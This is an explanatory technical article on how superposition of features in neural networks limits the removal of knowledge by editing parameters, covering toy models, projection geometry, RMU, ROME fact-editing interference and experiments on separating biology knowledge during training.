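# Superposition and the limits of removing knowledge by editing parameters

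## Features, neurons and what it means to remove knowledge

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a neural network represents in its internal numbers. Superposition occurs when a layer of the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so features in superposition overlap. This matters for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular data, or a particular ability, from a model after training, because an edit meant for one feature may also change another that shares the same numbers.

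### Weights, neurons and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. This is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each output position is a neuron, and the number it produces is its activation.

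Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, the second has 0.5 and 0.5, and both biases are zero. The input (2, 1) produces the activations 1 and 1.5. The input (1, 2) produces 0 and 1.5, because the first neuron's sum is −1 and ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. Activations change with the input, but the weights and biases are fixed once training ends, so they must contain whatever the model has learned. Training sets them by gradient descent, which measures the loss (for a language model, how poorly it predicted the next piece of text) and adjusts each of them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

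Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models rarely seem to stand for one feature each. They instead treated a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across all the neurons of a layer. If two features have directions w₁ and w₂ and are present with strengths f₁ and f₂, the layer holds the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. A neuron in the next layer can pick out the first feature if its weights are w₁. The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though gender were a direction.

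The definition of a feature is less clear. Elhage and colleagues settled on defining it as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

### Superposition in a toy model

To see when features overlap, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on synthetic data whose features they knew. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses these n numbers into m hidden dimensions, h = Wx, where m is less than n, and then computes a reconstruction of the input, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on features the experimenters designated as important.

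With five features and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how sparse they are. When all features are active all the time, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network stores only the two most important features, however sparse the data.

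*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, gives an example with two features that are each independently on with probability p and otherwise off. The network has a single hidden number, h = f₁ − f₂, and estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are correct when at most one feature is on. When both are on, h is zero and the network estimates both as off. This happens with probability p² and causes an error on each feature, so the total expected error is 2p². If the network instead stored the first feature perfectly and always estimated the second as off, the expected error would be p. When p is 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 if the features share the hidden number and 0.1 if they don't. When p is 0.01, the figures are 0.0002 and 0.01.

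Sparsity keeps the error from overlap small because overlapping features interfere only when they are active at the same time, which is much rarer than either one being active. The ReLU is just as necessary, because a purely linear readout of the same hidden number explains at most half of the variance of each feature, no matter how small p gets.

The pentagon works in a similar way. At 90% sparsity, about 33% of inputs have exactly one active feature out of the five and only about 8% have two or more, so the single-feature inputs matter most. When feature i is active alone, the readout for another feature j picks up the overlap between their directions, which is the interference. If the overlap is negative, ReLU removes it without a bias. If it is positive but small, a negative bias can push it below zero so that ReLU removes it too. In a regular pentagon with directions of length one, each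 feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, so a bias is needed only for the neighbours. However, the bias also lowers the readout of the active feature.

Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, ReLU recovers it exactly. When all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, so the hidden layer is the same as for an empty input and no decoder can distinguish the two.

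Interference can be less severe in many dimensions than in two. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a wide layer can hold many features with little overlap between any two. Some overlap is still unavoidable. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the toy model with equally important features and finds, as expected, that up to m features can stay perpendicular but more than m must overlap, even if the network still drops some of the n features.

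Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear what carries over from these models to real networks. The overlap also affects the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied what they call "weight superposition" in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and described it as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

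A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces such neurons because five features cannot each have their own neuron when there are only two. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with a simple example. Two features in two dimensions each start on their own neuron, and the whole arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. The first neuron now holds 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and the second holds 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the two feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back restores the original arrangement exactly.

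In the rotated layer, one feature can be removed without affecting the other by silencing a direction instead of a single neuron. Silencing the second neuron leaves only the difference between the two features, which is not enough to recover either. Silencing the direction (0.71, 0.71) removes the first feature completely and leaves the second intact. With five features in a plane, no choice of axes separates them all, because a linear change of basis can rotate or stretch the plane but cannot create five independent directions in two dimensions.

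Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from superposition and how much from other causes. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. They cite a finding that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form coherent-looking patterns about as often as those that most strongly activate a trained neuron. This casts doubt on the observation of polysemanticity itself. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence about which of the two obstacles an editor faces.

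### What counts as removal

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that information can't be deleted from a model the way a record can be erased from a database, because nobody can cleanly identify the part of the parameters that holds it. The dependable way to remove a document is to train a new model without it, which is often prohibitively expensive. Retraining also only removes items that someone can identify in the training data. A concept such as Spiderman appears in many documents and images, and a model trained without the obvious ones may still produce something like him.

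Researchers usually set up the task with two datasets, a forget set that represents the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents what the model must keep. The definition of success depends on whether the target is a set of examples, a fact or a whole capability.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between removing examples and removing capabilities with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. If the aim is to undo the effect of those three examples, the ideal result is the model that training would have produced without them. That model still recognises the two circles, because the training data contain plenty of others, but it gets the star wrong, because other stars are scarce. If the aim is to remove the ability to recognise circles and stars, the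 model should fail on all of them, including those outside the forget set. The forget set is then only a sample from which the method has to generalise. In practice it may be impossible to list every training example of a behaviour, so exactly what the method should remove is uncertain.

Facts raise a different difficulty because several documents can support the same fact. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) uses the example of a model trained on a *Washington Post* article that the developer is allowed to use and a *New York Times* article that it is not. It argues for removing only what the *Times* article added. To remove a fact that both articles support, the developer would also have to remove what the *Post* article contributed. Facts also imply one another, which *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives as a reason why it is hard to decide which questions an edited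 model should still be able to answer.

Bogen and colleagues also distinguish removal from suppression, which stops content from appearing in a model's outputs but can leave the underlying information in the network. A model that declines to answer may still contain the answer, so the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) does not accept refusal alone as proof of removal.

Collateral damage is the loss of performance on anything other than the knowledge to remove. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) measure how much the loss on the retain set rises for a given rise in loss on the forget set. They define entanglement as the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure in a network, whether in representations, processing pathways or parameters. Superposition is one way to share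 structure, but biology and medicine may also share it simply because they draw on the same facts. In their experiments, they try to remove knowledge of biology and test separately on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. They don't use text from these neighbouring subjects during unlearning, so the training objective doesn't directly protect performance on them.

### Gradient ascent, RMU and the WMDP questions

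The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the text to be forgotten. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied it to the usual training loss, −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is low when the model predicts each token xₜ of a text well from the tokens before it. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model could reproduce it no better than text it had never seen. Later versions usually add ordinary training on the retain set and minimise the retain loss minus λ times the forget loss, where λ sets the balance. Wybitul and colleagues stop soon after the forget loss passes that of a model trained without the biology articles, because they think any further rise reflects general degradation of the model.

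Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations inside the network instead of on predictions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, draw a random direction u once and keep it fixed. On forget text, they train the model so that its activations at a chosen layer move towards c·u, where c is a large enough number to make the activations unusually long. Their experiments suggested that later layers have trouble processing such activations. On retain text, they penalise any departure from the activations of the original model. The full loss is

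L = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² on forget text + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² on retain text,

where h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the change, and α sets how strongly to protect the retain text. Only the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it change. For biology, the forget text consisted of research papers related to the test questions, and the retain text came from Wikipedia.

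The same work supplied the test that much of this literature uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) lists 1,273 questions in the biology part, WMDP-Bio. WMDP's questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would help people who want to misuse it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a successful method should bring a model's score close to that. To check whether a method has also damaged other knowledge, researchers commonly use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects.

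An average over many subjects can hide damage to subjects close to the one being removed. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open language model, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the MMLU average fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But within MMLU, the model lost its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which RMU was supposed to preserve.

### Choosing weights or choosing features

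In RMU and gradient ascent, the optimiser determines which weights change and by how much. A more targeted approach would first locate a capability in the model and then edit only that part. Two families of methods take this approach, and the central question is whether it can work without harming other abilities.

Parameter-level removal scores each weight by its importance to the forget set relative to the retain set, then shrinks, zeroes or retrains the highest-scoring weights. The score often comes from Fisher information, an estimate of how sharply the loss rises when a weight changes. Feature-level removal first looks for features, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second model that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The method then suppresses the features that respond to the forget set, either in the activations or by changing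 the weights.

A method that scores single weights can go wrong because a capability lies along a combination of many weights, as the first feature did in the rotated layer. Learned features might correct that, but they are still directions in the same crowded space, and finding the right direction is not enough to remove it without affecting the others.

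## What removing one overlapping feature costs the others

The case that superposition makes clean removal impossible is a short argument:

1. A layer represents more features than it has dimensions.
2. Some feature directions therefore overlap.
3. A linear edit that deletes one direction changes every feature that overlaps it.
4. Removing a feature therefore harms others.

A linear edit multiplies the layer's activations h by the same matrix P for every input. Editing weights can have the same effect. If the next layer computes Wh, replacing its weight matrix W with WP affects that layer in the same way as replacing h with Ph. Depending on the geometry, the edit can remove anywhere from a fraction of a percent of another feature to all of it.

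### Do features outnumber dimensions and overlap?

Features are easiest to count at the output of a language model, where a matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Language models have vocabularies of more than fifty thousand tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treat each token as a feature. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and concluded from the lengths and overlaps of the rows that these models are in superposition.

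Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only the output matrix. The features of the middle layers are unknown, so nobody can count them. Some concepts also seem to occupy several dimensions or follow a curve, in which case counting one direction per feature would be wrong.

Having more than d features in d dimensions guarantees only that at least two features overlap. With 1,000 dimensions, 999 features could each have their own dimension while all the others share the last one, and deleting any of the 999 would not affect the other features. Something similar happens in one of the toy models that Shi and colleagues review, where sufficiently important features get their own dimensions.

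If n directions in d dimensions all have length one, their squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, come to at least n(n − d)/d. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which is close to 1/d when n is much larger than d. Liu and colleagues scaled the rows of the output matrices to length one and found that the average squared overlap falls roughly as 1/d. Random directions would give about the same average, so this doesn't show that training arranges the tokens in any special way.

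Their toy models also give a reason to expect exceptions. The more frequent features had overlaps close to the minimum, but only about d²/2 features can be arranged this way, and the rarer ones overlapped more. If language models behave the same way, deleting a rare feature would damage other features more than the average suggests.

### Three features in a plane

The earlier example of three features at 120 degrees to one another shows what a deletion does. Let w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Any two overlap by −0.5.

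The obvious way to delete the first feature is to remove the part of the activations along w₁, which here means setting the first coordinate to zero. The orthogonal projection P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ does this. The first feature disappears, the second becomes (0, 0.87) and the third becomes (0, −0.87), so the second and third each keep 3/4 of their squared length. In general, as Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) note in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, a feature whose overlap with the deleted direction is ρ keeps 1 − ρ² of its squared length. The loss therefore ranges from nothing for a perpendicular feature to everything for an exactly opposite one.

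Squared length is a useful measure because it equals the reading from an unchanged readout. If the next layer reads the second feature along w₂, as in the toy model, the feature at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 before the deletion and 0.75 after it. The loss is greater when both surviving features are present at strength 1. Each gives a reading of 0.5 before the deletion, but afterwards they cancel out, and the layer's activations are the same as for an empty input.

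An oblique, or slanted, projection can also remove w₁, by moving activations parallel to w₁ onto a line that isn't perpendicular to it. If that line runs along w₂, the second feature doesn't change. But w₃ equals −w₁ − w₂, so sending w₁ to zero sends w₃ to −w₂. The third feature keeps its full length but now points in the opposite direction to the second.

| Edit | Reading of feature 2 when alone | Reading of feature 3 when alone | Readings when both are active |
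|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 and 0 |
| Slanted projection that protects feature 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

Any linear edit that removes w₁ produces the zeros in the last column. The three directions add up to zero, so a linear map that sends w₁ to zero must send w₂ and w₃ to opposite vectors.

### The average cost in a larger layer

The same calculation works for any number of features if they are evenly spread. Take n unit feature directions wᵢ in d dimensions, and suppose that their squared overlaps with any unit direction add up to the same total, whichever direction is chosen. That total is n/d, because the features' squared lengths add up to n and are split equally among d perpendicular directions. In matrix form, the sum of all wᵢwᵢᵀ is (n/d)I. The triangle and the pentagon both satisfy this condition, and Shi and colleagues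 note that such arrangements are exactly those with the smallest possible total overlap.

Deleting one feature with an orthogonal projection removes a squared length of n/d across all the features. The deleted feature accounts for 1 of this, so the others lose n/d − 1 between them. Deleting k perpendicular feature directions removes kn/d in total, of which the deleted features account for k. The remaining n − k features therefore each lose, on average,

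k(n/d − 1) / (n − k)

of their squared length. For the triangle, with n = 3, d = 2 and k = 1, this gives 0.5/2, or the quarter found above.

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, deleting one feature removes an average of about 0.09% of the squared length of each remaining feature. Deleting 100 removes about 9%. The loss per feature is small when only one is deleted because it is spread across the other 9,999, but together they lose as much squared length as nine whole features contain.

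Adding features to an already crowded layer barely changes the average loss to the remaining features. Deleting 100 directions causes an average loss of 9.1% with 10,000 features and 9.9% with 100,000, and the average never exceeds k/d, which is 10% here. With only 1,100 features, it would be 1%. So once features far outnumber dimensions, the average loss depends almost entirely on the share of dimensions the edit deletes.

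The total loss depends only on the number of dimensions the deleted directions span, so the formula also holds when those directions aren't perpendicular, as long as none of them is a combination of the others. The loss is smaller if the target features lie close enough together to span fewer dimensions. For example, if 100 target features span only 20 dimensions, the total loss is 20 × 10 = 200. The targets account for 100 of that, and the other 9,900 features lose about 1% each.

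It is hard to say how large k would be for a real capability. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tests a method that removes a single discrete concept, such as gender in word embeddings, by deleting a chosen number of dimensions. The concept was harder to recover when the method preserved fewer dimensions. Removing even one concept can therefore require deleting many dimensions if the aim is to stop more than the simplest attempts at recovery, and knowledge of biology would presumably involve many concepts.

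The formula assumes that all features have the same length and that the deleted ones are no more crowded than the rest. It also gives only the average loss, which may be spread unevenly. In the pentagon, deleting one feature removes 37.5% of the others on average, but its two neighbours lose only about 10% each and the other two lose 65% each. In the layer with 10,000 features, an average loss of 0.09% could mean that nine features, perhaps all from one neighbouring subject, are lost entirely and the rest lose nothing.

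### Protecting a chosen feature

Since a slanted projection can keep one feature intact, an editor might hope to use it to protect whatever matters most. Samanta and colleagues prove what this costs. Let u be the direction of feature A, which should stay, and v the direction of feature B, which should go. Both have length one and their overlap is ρ. If a linear map P leaves u unchanged and sends v to zero, it must stretch some direction by a factor of at least

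(1 − ρ²)^(−1/2).

To prove this, we split u into a part along v and a part along a perpendicular unit vector s, so that u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·s. P removes the part along v but must still return u, so it sends s to u/√(1 − ρ²), which is longer than s by exactly the stated factor. If A and B are exact opposites, then u = −v, and no linear map can keep one and delete the other.

The factor hardly matters for small overlaps, but it grows quickly as the overlap approaches 1. It is 1.005 at an overlap of 0.1, 1.15 at 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. The map also stretches anything else that lies along s, including parts of other features and any noise.

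When two features are nearly parallel, a map can't remove almost all of one and leave the other almost unchanged unless it stretches some vectors by a large factor. If the map moves A by at most δ, leaves at most ε of B and stretches no vector by more than a factor of K, then δ + |ρ|ε must be at least 1 − K√(1 − ρ²). With an overlap of 0.99, complete deletion of B and a stretch of at most 2, A must move by at least about 72% of its length. Samanta and colleagues stress that these limits apply to a feature's contribution to the hidden layer and don't directly give the error at the output.

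When features are evenly spread, protecting A while deleting v makes the other features, taken together, change more. A projection that deletes only v changes each feature wⱼ by −(a·wⱼ)v, where a is some vector whose overlap with v is 1. The squared changes of all n features add up to (n/d)‖a‖². This total is smallest when a equals v, which gives the orthogonal projection. Protecting A requires an a that is perpendicular to u, and the smallest such a raises the total by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). In the triangle, the total rises from 1.5 to 2. At an overlap of 0.9, it would be more than five times as large as with the orthogonal projection.

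Real activations are not evenly spread, so a slanted projection can change them less than a perpendicular one. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for removing a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it, gives an example with two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 at random. The concept is an independent +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is the sum of the two. Setting the second coordinate to zero removes the concept and moves the data by an average squared distance of 2. Replacing the second coordinate with a copy of the first also removes the concept, but the average squared distance is only 1 because this keeps the part of the second coordinate that is unrelated to the concept.

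In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried this kind of protection on Llama language models. Their method, SPLICE, removes one concept without changing the activations' covariance with another. In one test, they tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions, such as that plumbers are men, while keeping factual information, such as that a waitress is a woman. They edited the last layer and measured how strongly each kind of information affected the choice between "he" and "she". The table shows the factor by which one point on each score multiplies the odds of "he", so a factor of 1 would mean no effect. SAL is an orthogonal projection, and the other two methods are oblique projections.

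| Edit | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes, but the orthogonal projection also removed much of the effect of facts. SPLICE preserved the effect of facts best, although in Llama 2 it had the side effect of making the model rely on facts more than before. Holstege and colleagues add that SPLICE can distort the activations and sometimes fails in middle layers.

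They also prove that all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without penalizing the size of its weights. A slanted projection therefore preserves no more linear information than an orthogonal one. It helps because the later layers of a language model are already trained, and it leaves the protected information in a form that they can still use.

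### Interference between edited facts

The same geometry appears when researchers edit facts directly in the weights. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, wanted to explain why language models deteriorate after dozens or hundreds of such edits. They analysed ROME, a method that treats one weight matrix W in a layer as a lookup table. A subject such as "Danielle Darrieux" produces a pattern of activations k, the key, and the matrix turns it into a value Wk, from which the model gets, for example, her native language. To replace this value with a new one, v′, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible on average, ROME changes the matrix to

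W′ = W + δ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where δ = v′ − Wk.

C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys already stored. Multiplying W′ by the edited key k gives v′, as intended. Multiplying it by the key kⱼ of some other fact gives the old value plus p·δ, where

p = kᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵀC⁻¹k.

The coefficient p measures the overlap between the two keys after whitening, a rescaling that gives the stored keys the same spread in every direction. If p is zero, the other fact doesn't change. Otherwise its value shifts by pδ, where δ is the change meant for the edited fact. Over a series of edits, the total shift is the sum of all pᵢδᵢ, which Hu and colleagues call the interference term. It affects the model's original facts as well as facts from earlier edits.

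With three keys at 120 degrees in a plane, whitening changes no angles and p is −0.5, so changing the first fact by δ shifts each of the other two by −δ/2. If the edit sets the first fact's value to zero, W′ = W(I − kkᵀ), which builds the orthogonal projection from the triangle example into the weights. When the keys are unevenly spread, the same edit produces an oblique projection, the kind LEACE uses.

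Hu and colleagues then measured p between 128 facts in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They chose facts that all the models could complete correctly and took the keys at the last token of each subject. Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps. Most values were close to zero, but a few were much larger. Within a family, the values were generally more concentrated around zero in larger models. In a separate experiment, they applied ROME to GPT-J repeatedly. The model's confidence in unrelated facts gradually fell until it could no longer complete them correctly.

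They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. The derivation shows that, with this editing formula, overlapping keys are enough to cause interference. It is less clear that the overlap comes from a shortage of dimensions. Even the smallest of the eleven models has 3,072 dimensions for these keys, so 128 keys could easily all be perpendicular. Each key also combines many features, so two keys may overlap because their subjects share features.

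The largest overlaps fit this second explanation. In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs of facts have a p of 1.00, and the next highest value is 0.13. The seven include the University of Washington being "based in" and "located in" Seattle, and the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues interpret such pairs as closely related knowledge. But another pair is Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1, which come from different companies. In all seven pairs, the two subjects end in the same letters or digits. Since the keys come from the last token, and the model has done little by the first layer to combine it with earlier tokens, a shared ending may explain much of the overlap.

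The GPT-J experiment is inconclusive because it doesn't test whether the facts with the largest overlaps fade first. Interference doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of edits, although Hu and colleagues suggest it does. The measured overlaps centre on zero, so shifts from different edits may partly cancel.

### When the cost is small or avoidable

A loss in the hidden layer doesn't always affect the model's behavior. Removing the first feature of the triangle leaves the other two pointing in opposite directions. A ReLU readout can still separate them unless both are active, which is rare if the features are sparse. On all other inputs, the only damage is that the readings are a quarter too low. A later layer could correct this by multiplying them by 4/3, but the editor would have to retrain that layer or adjust it by hand.

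This tolerance is probably weakest for closely related knowledge, because features from neighbouring subjects often appear in the same text. Shi and colleagues note that features that are often active together may need more separation, or may point in similar directions and help reconstruct each other. If they point in similar directions, deleting one also removes part of what helps the model represent the other.

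More powerful decoders can tolerate the loss of more dimensions. Shi and colleagues review results showing that if only s of n features are active at once and their directions are suitably arranged, an algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can recover all of them exactly. The number of dimensions it needs grows only as s·log(n/s). With ten active features out of 10,000, a layer with 900 dimensions may therefore hold enough information, as one with 1,000 does. But the later layers of a language model apply fixed weights that were fitted to the original activations, so they may not be able to use the information that remains.

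The editor can also use a nonlinear edit that changes the activations only when the unwanted feature seems to be present. In the triangle, such an edit measures the first feature along w₁ and subtracts that amount of w₁ if the reading is positive. When the second or third feature is active alone, the reading is −0.5, so nothing changes. Nothing changes when those two are active together, either. When the first feature is active alone, the edit removes it completely. The limits on linear maps no longer apply because the edit treats different inputs differently. Samanta and colleagues also found in small autoencoders that a nonlinear output can suppress one of two opposite features and leave the other's output unchanged, though this doesn't show that the suppressed feature is gone from the hidden layer.

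The difficulty is then detecting the feature, which overlap also affects. Suppose the first feature is active at strength 0.3 and the second at strength 1. The reading along w₁ is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the edit does nothing and the first feature's contribution stays in the activations. Positive overlap can instead trigger the edit when the unwanted feature is absent, as happens in the pentagon when a neighbour is at full strength. A threshold above the two features' overlap of 0.31 prevents this but lets weak activations of the unwanted feature through. Methods that suppress sparse autoencoder features only when they are active face the same trade-off.

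## Whether shared representations cause damage in trained language models

The geometry of superposition predicts that removing knowledge will damage whatever overlaps with it in the network. This is hard to test in a trained language model, because subjects that overlap in the network usually overlap in content too. If removing biology harms medicine more than it harms football, either kind of overlap could be responsible.

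In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning in image classifiers. They sorted the training images by how far each one's representation lay from the average and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. Every unlearning method did worse on the sets whose representations were more mixed with those of the retained images. However, the sets also contained different images, which may have been harder to forget for other reasons. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and changed the model instead.

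### Keeping biology apart during training

They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, formed the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent group, and everything else was the retain set.

To separate biology from the rest, they used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). SGTM reserves a small part of the network for biology before training starts. In each of the 16 layers, this part consists of one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in the block that follows. The training step then depends on the article:

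1. For a biology article, the whole network makes its prediction and computes gradients as usual. SGTM then sets the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
2. For a random 10% of the other articles, SGTM sets the reserved weights to zero before the network makes its prediction. The unreserved weights therefore learn to work without them. The reserved weights don't change, because their activations are zero and they receive no gradient.
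3. For the remaining 90% of the other articles, training is normal and all weights can change.

The first rule restricts only where the network can store what it learns from biology articles. The network still uses the unreserved weights to process those articles, so it can draw on features those weights learned from other text.

The six models were trained with SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps, and normally before that. Shilov and colleagues designed SGTM so that a developer could delete the reserved weights after training. Wybitul and colleagues left these weights in place and gave the unlearning methods no information about them.

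### Three measures of separation

To check that SGTM had separated biology from the rest, the researchers ran test articles through each model and took the final layer's hidden states. They averaged these over all positions in a text to get one vector per text, and scaled each vector to length one. They then compared the vectors of two groups of texts in three ways.

The Variance Entanglement Score (VES), which comes from Zhao and colleagues, compares the spread within the groups to the distance between them:

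VES = (V_F + V_R) / ½(‖μ_F − μ‖² + ‖μ_R − μ‖²).

Here μ_F and μ_R are the mean vectors of the forget and retain texts, V_F and V_R are the average squared distances of each group's texts from that group's mean, and μ is the mean of all texts. A lower score means more separation.

The maximum mean discrepancy compares whole distributions using a similarity function that is high for nearby vectors and falls towards zero with distance. It adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one group would have to move to match the other. It projects both groups onto 512 random directions, calculates the squared distance along each and averages the results. Higher values of both measures mean more separation.

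By all three measures, biology moved away from both the retain set and the adjacent subjects as the share of SGTM steps increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two clusters than to an evenly spaced series. The adjacent subjects also moved away from the retain set, although SGTM treated these two groups identically. That change was three to four times smaller, and Wybitul and colleagues suspect it comes from biology content in the adjacent articles.

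### Unlearning in the six models

They then applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent puts more emphasis on tokens the model predicts confidently, and also trains on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights far from their original values. The third method was RMU.

Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings for each model and method and compared the best resulting trade-offs at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. This rise means that the model gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The table compares the most separated models with the one trained without SGTM.

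| Unlearning method | Rise in retain loss | Rise in loss on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times smaller, error bars overlap | Smaller on average, error bars overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times smaller | No clear difference |

The gradient ascent result is the most convincing because the benefit extends to the adjacent subjects, which the training objective doesn't protect. Weight divergence never uses biology text, so nothing directs it specifically at biology. This may be why separation helped it less.

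RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained knowledge as weight divergence, so the choice of method mattered far more than how separated the model was. The damage from RMU was so small that Wybitul and colleagues couldn't tell whether separation also reduced it on adjacent subjects. The model with 20% SGTM also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, although its representations were much less separated.

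The error bars come from repeating unlearning five times on the same six models. They don't include the variation from training each model again, so a chance difference between two training runs could affect all five repetitions.

### What else SGTM changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. It probably also changed where the model stores biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove, and found that Spanish text mostly produced gradients in the reserved weights even with the masking turned off. If biology text does the same here, gradient ascent will mainly alter weights that the rest of the network has learned to work without. The damage could then fall even if biology features overlap with other features as much as before. This would still count as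 less entanglement, because entanglement includes shared parameters, but it would not be evidence about superposition.

The models may also have started with different amounts of biology knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues used SGTM throughout training and left the reserved weights in place, the model predicted biology only as well as a normal model trained with 15% of the compute. The most heavily masked model in the later experiment used the same settings, so it probably contained less biology knowledge to remove. Wybitul and colleagues measure each model's losses relative to their starting values, but a rise of 0.4 may not mean that the same amount of knowledge was removed from a model that started with less.

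The measures of separation don't detect superposition either. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first only marks the subject, and the second carries the content of both subjects. Biology texts lie at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and other texts at (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The VES is 3.6. If the model marks the subject more strongly, so that 0.6 and 0.8 are swapped, the score falls to 1.1, indicating better separation. Yet both subjects still use the same direction for their content, so deleting it would harm both.

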